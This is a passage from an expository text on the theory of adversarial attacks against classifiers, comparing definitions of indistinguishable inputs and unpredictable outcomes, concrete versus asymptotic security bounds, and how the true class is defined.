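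After training, a mitigating defender draws a few hundred more examples to strengthen the model, then answers with the stronger model. The hardest input the attacker can extract from f is at about level 10,100, which the stronger model can handle. The theorem requires the attacker to draw far fewer than 10,000 examples, since otherwise the attacker could build harder inputs directly.

This attacker, like a draw-unaware attacker, knows f completely and lacks only what the defender keeps secret. But the secret here is knowledge that improves the answers, whereas the noise values hidden from a draw-unaware attacker contain no such knowledge.

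### Indistinguishable inputs and unpredictable outcomes

Indistinguishability and unpredictability both mean that someone can't guess a bit, but the guesser is different:

| | Indistinguishable inputs | Unpredictable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to guess | The defender | The attacker |
| What the guess is about | Whether an input is part of an attack | Whether an altered input will succeed |
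| Whom the uncertainty is meant to help | The attacker | The defender |

An attack can be unpredictable in Sharad and colleagues' sense and still meet Głuch and colleagues' definition. In the task with the circle, the attacker doesn't know the defender's estimate of the line and can't tell which encrypted points the defender will get wrong. The defender gets about 10 per cent of them wrong, or about 5 per cent of all the attacker's inputs, since only half are encrypted. The best guess for each encrypted point is therefore that the defender will classify it correctly, which is right about 90 per cent of the time. Sharad and colleagues define unpredictability for single samples, but Głuch and colleagues count errors over the whole batch, so the attacker can meet their definition without predicting any single result.

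Indistinguishability also affects how much unpredictability helps a defender. Unpredictable failures matter only if they have consequences for the attacker, as they did for the intruder whose blocked file alerted the security staff. If a failed attack looks like an ordinary input and receives an ordinary label, nobody has a reason to react, and the attacker can continue. This is less of a problem for a malware filter, because correctly labeling a file as malware raises an alarm. A defender who relies on random outcomes therefore also needs a way to notice failed attacks.

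### Fixed sizes and the missing true class

All these definitions describe families of tasks whose input size n grows without limit, but a real classifier takes inputs of one fixed size. An attack that takes n¹⁰ steps counts as efficient, yet for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, it would take about 10³⁵ steps, far beyond any computer. A useful bound for a particular network would need specific numbers, for example that no attacker with 2⁸⁰ gates wins with a probability above 0.05. Garg and colleagues note that their definition can be written with concrete bounds, but they prove none for a natural image classifier.

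The main theorem of Głuch and colleagues is also hard to apply, because it doesn't give a method for finding the scheme it proves to exist. Their proof allows for up to about 2²⁹⁹⁰⁰ different circuits of only 1,000 gates, which is too many to search. They suggest as a rule of thumb that a defender should use about the square of the attacker's computation, and that the failure of such a defence is evidence of a transferable attack. This evidence is weak, since the defender may have chosen the wrong circuit.

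Definitions of a successful attack also differ in how they use the true class. Garg and colleagues list three winning conditions from the literature: the label of x′ differs from the true class of x, it differs from the true class of x′, or it is wrong and the true class has not changed. These agree only if no permitted distortion changes the true class, which image researchers have to assume. Definitions without a distortion limit require a correct answer, or a rule for judging answers, for every input an attacker could send, including a blend of a cat and a dog. They also require a fixed distribution of ordinary inputs, which nobody can write down for photographs. Points on a circle and signed messages have exact definitions of both, so theorems about them can be proved, but photographs would first need such definitions.
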